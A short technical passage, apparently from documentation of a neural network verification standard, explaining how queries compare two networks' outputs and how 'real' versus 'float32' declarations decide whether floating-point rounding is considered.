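The query is whether the two networks' outputs can differ by more than 0.04 on the same input. The statement `isomorphic-to` means the networks have the same layout but may have different weights, so a verifier can pair their neurons and track the differences. For two runs of one network, as in global robustness, `equal-to` requires both declarations to use the same file. With version 1.0, engineers had to merge the networks into one file first, so they verified a file that they didn't deploy.

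If a query declares values as `real`, the verifier may ignore rounding, and readers of the query can see that the result may not hold in floating-point arithmetic. If it declares them as `float32`, the query is about the rounded calculation that ONNX specifies. The standard does not convert between number types, so a query cannot directly compare a 32-bit output with a 16-bit one. To compare networks with such outputs, an engineer has to declare both outputs as `real`, which leaves rounding out of the comparison.
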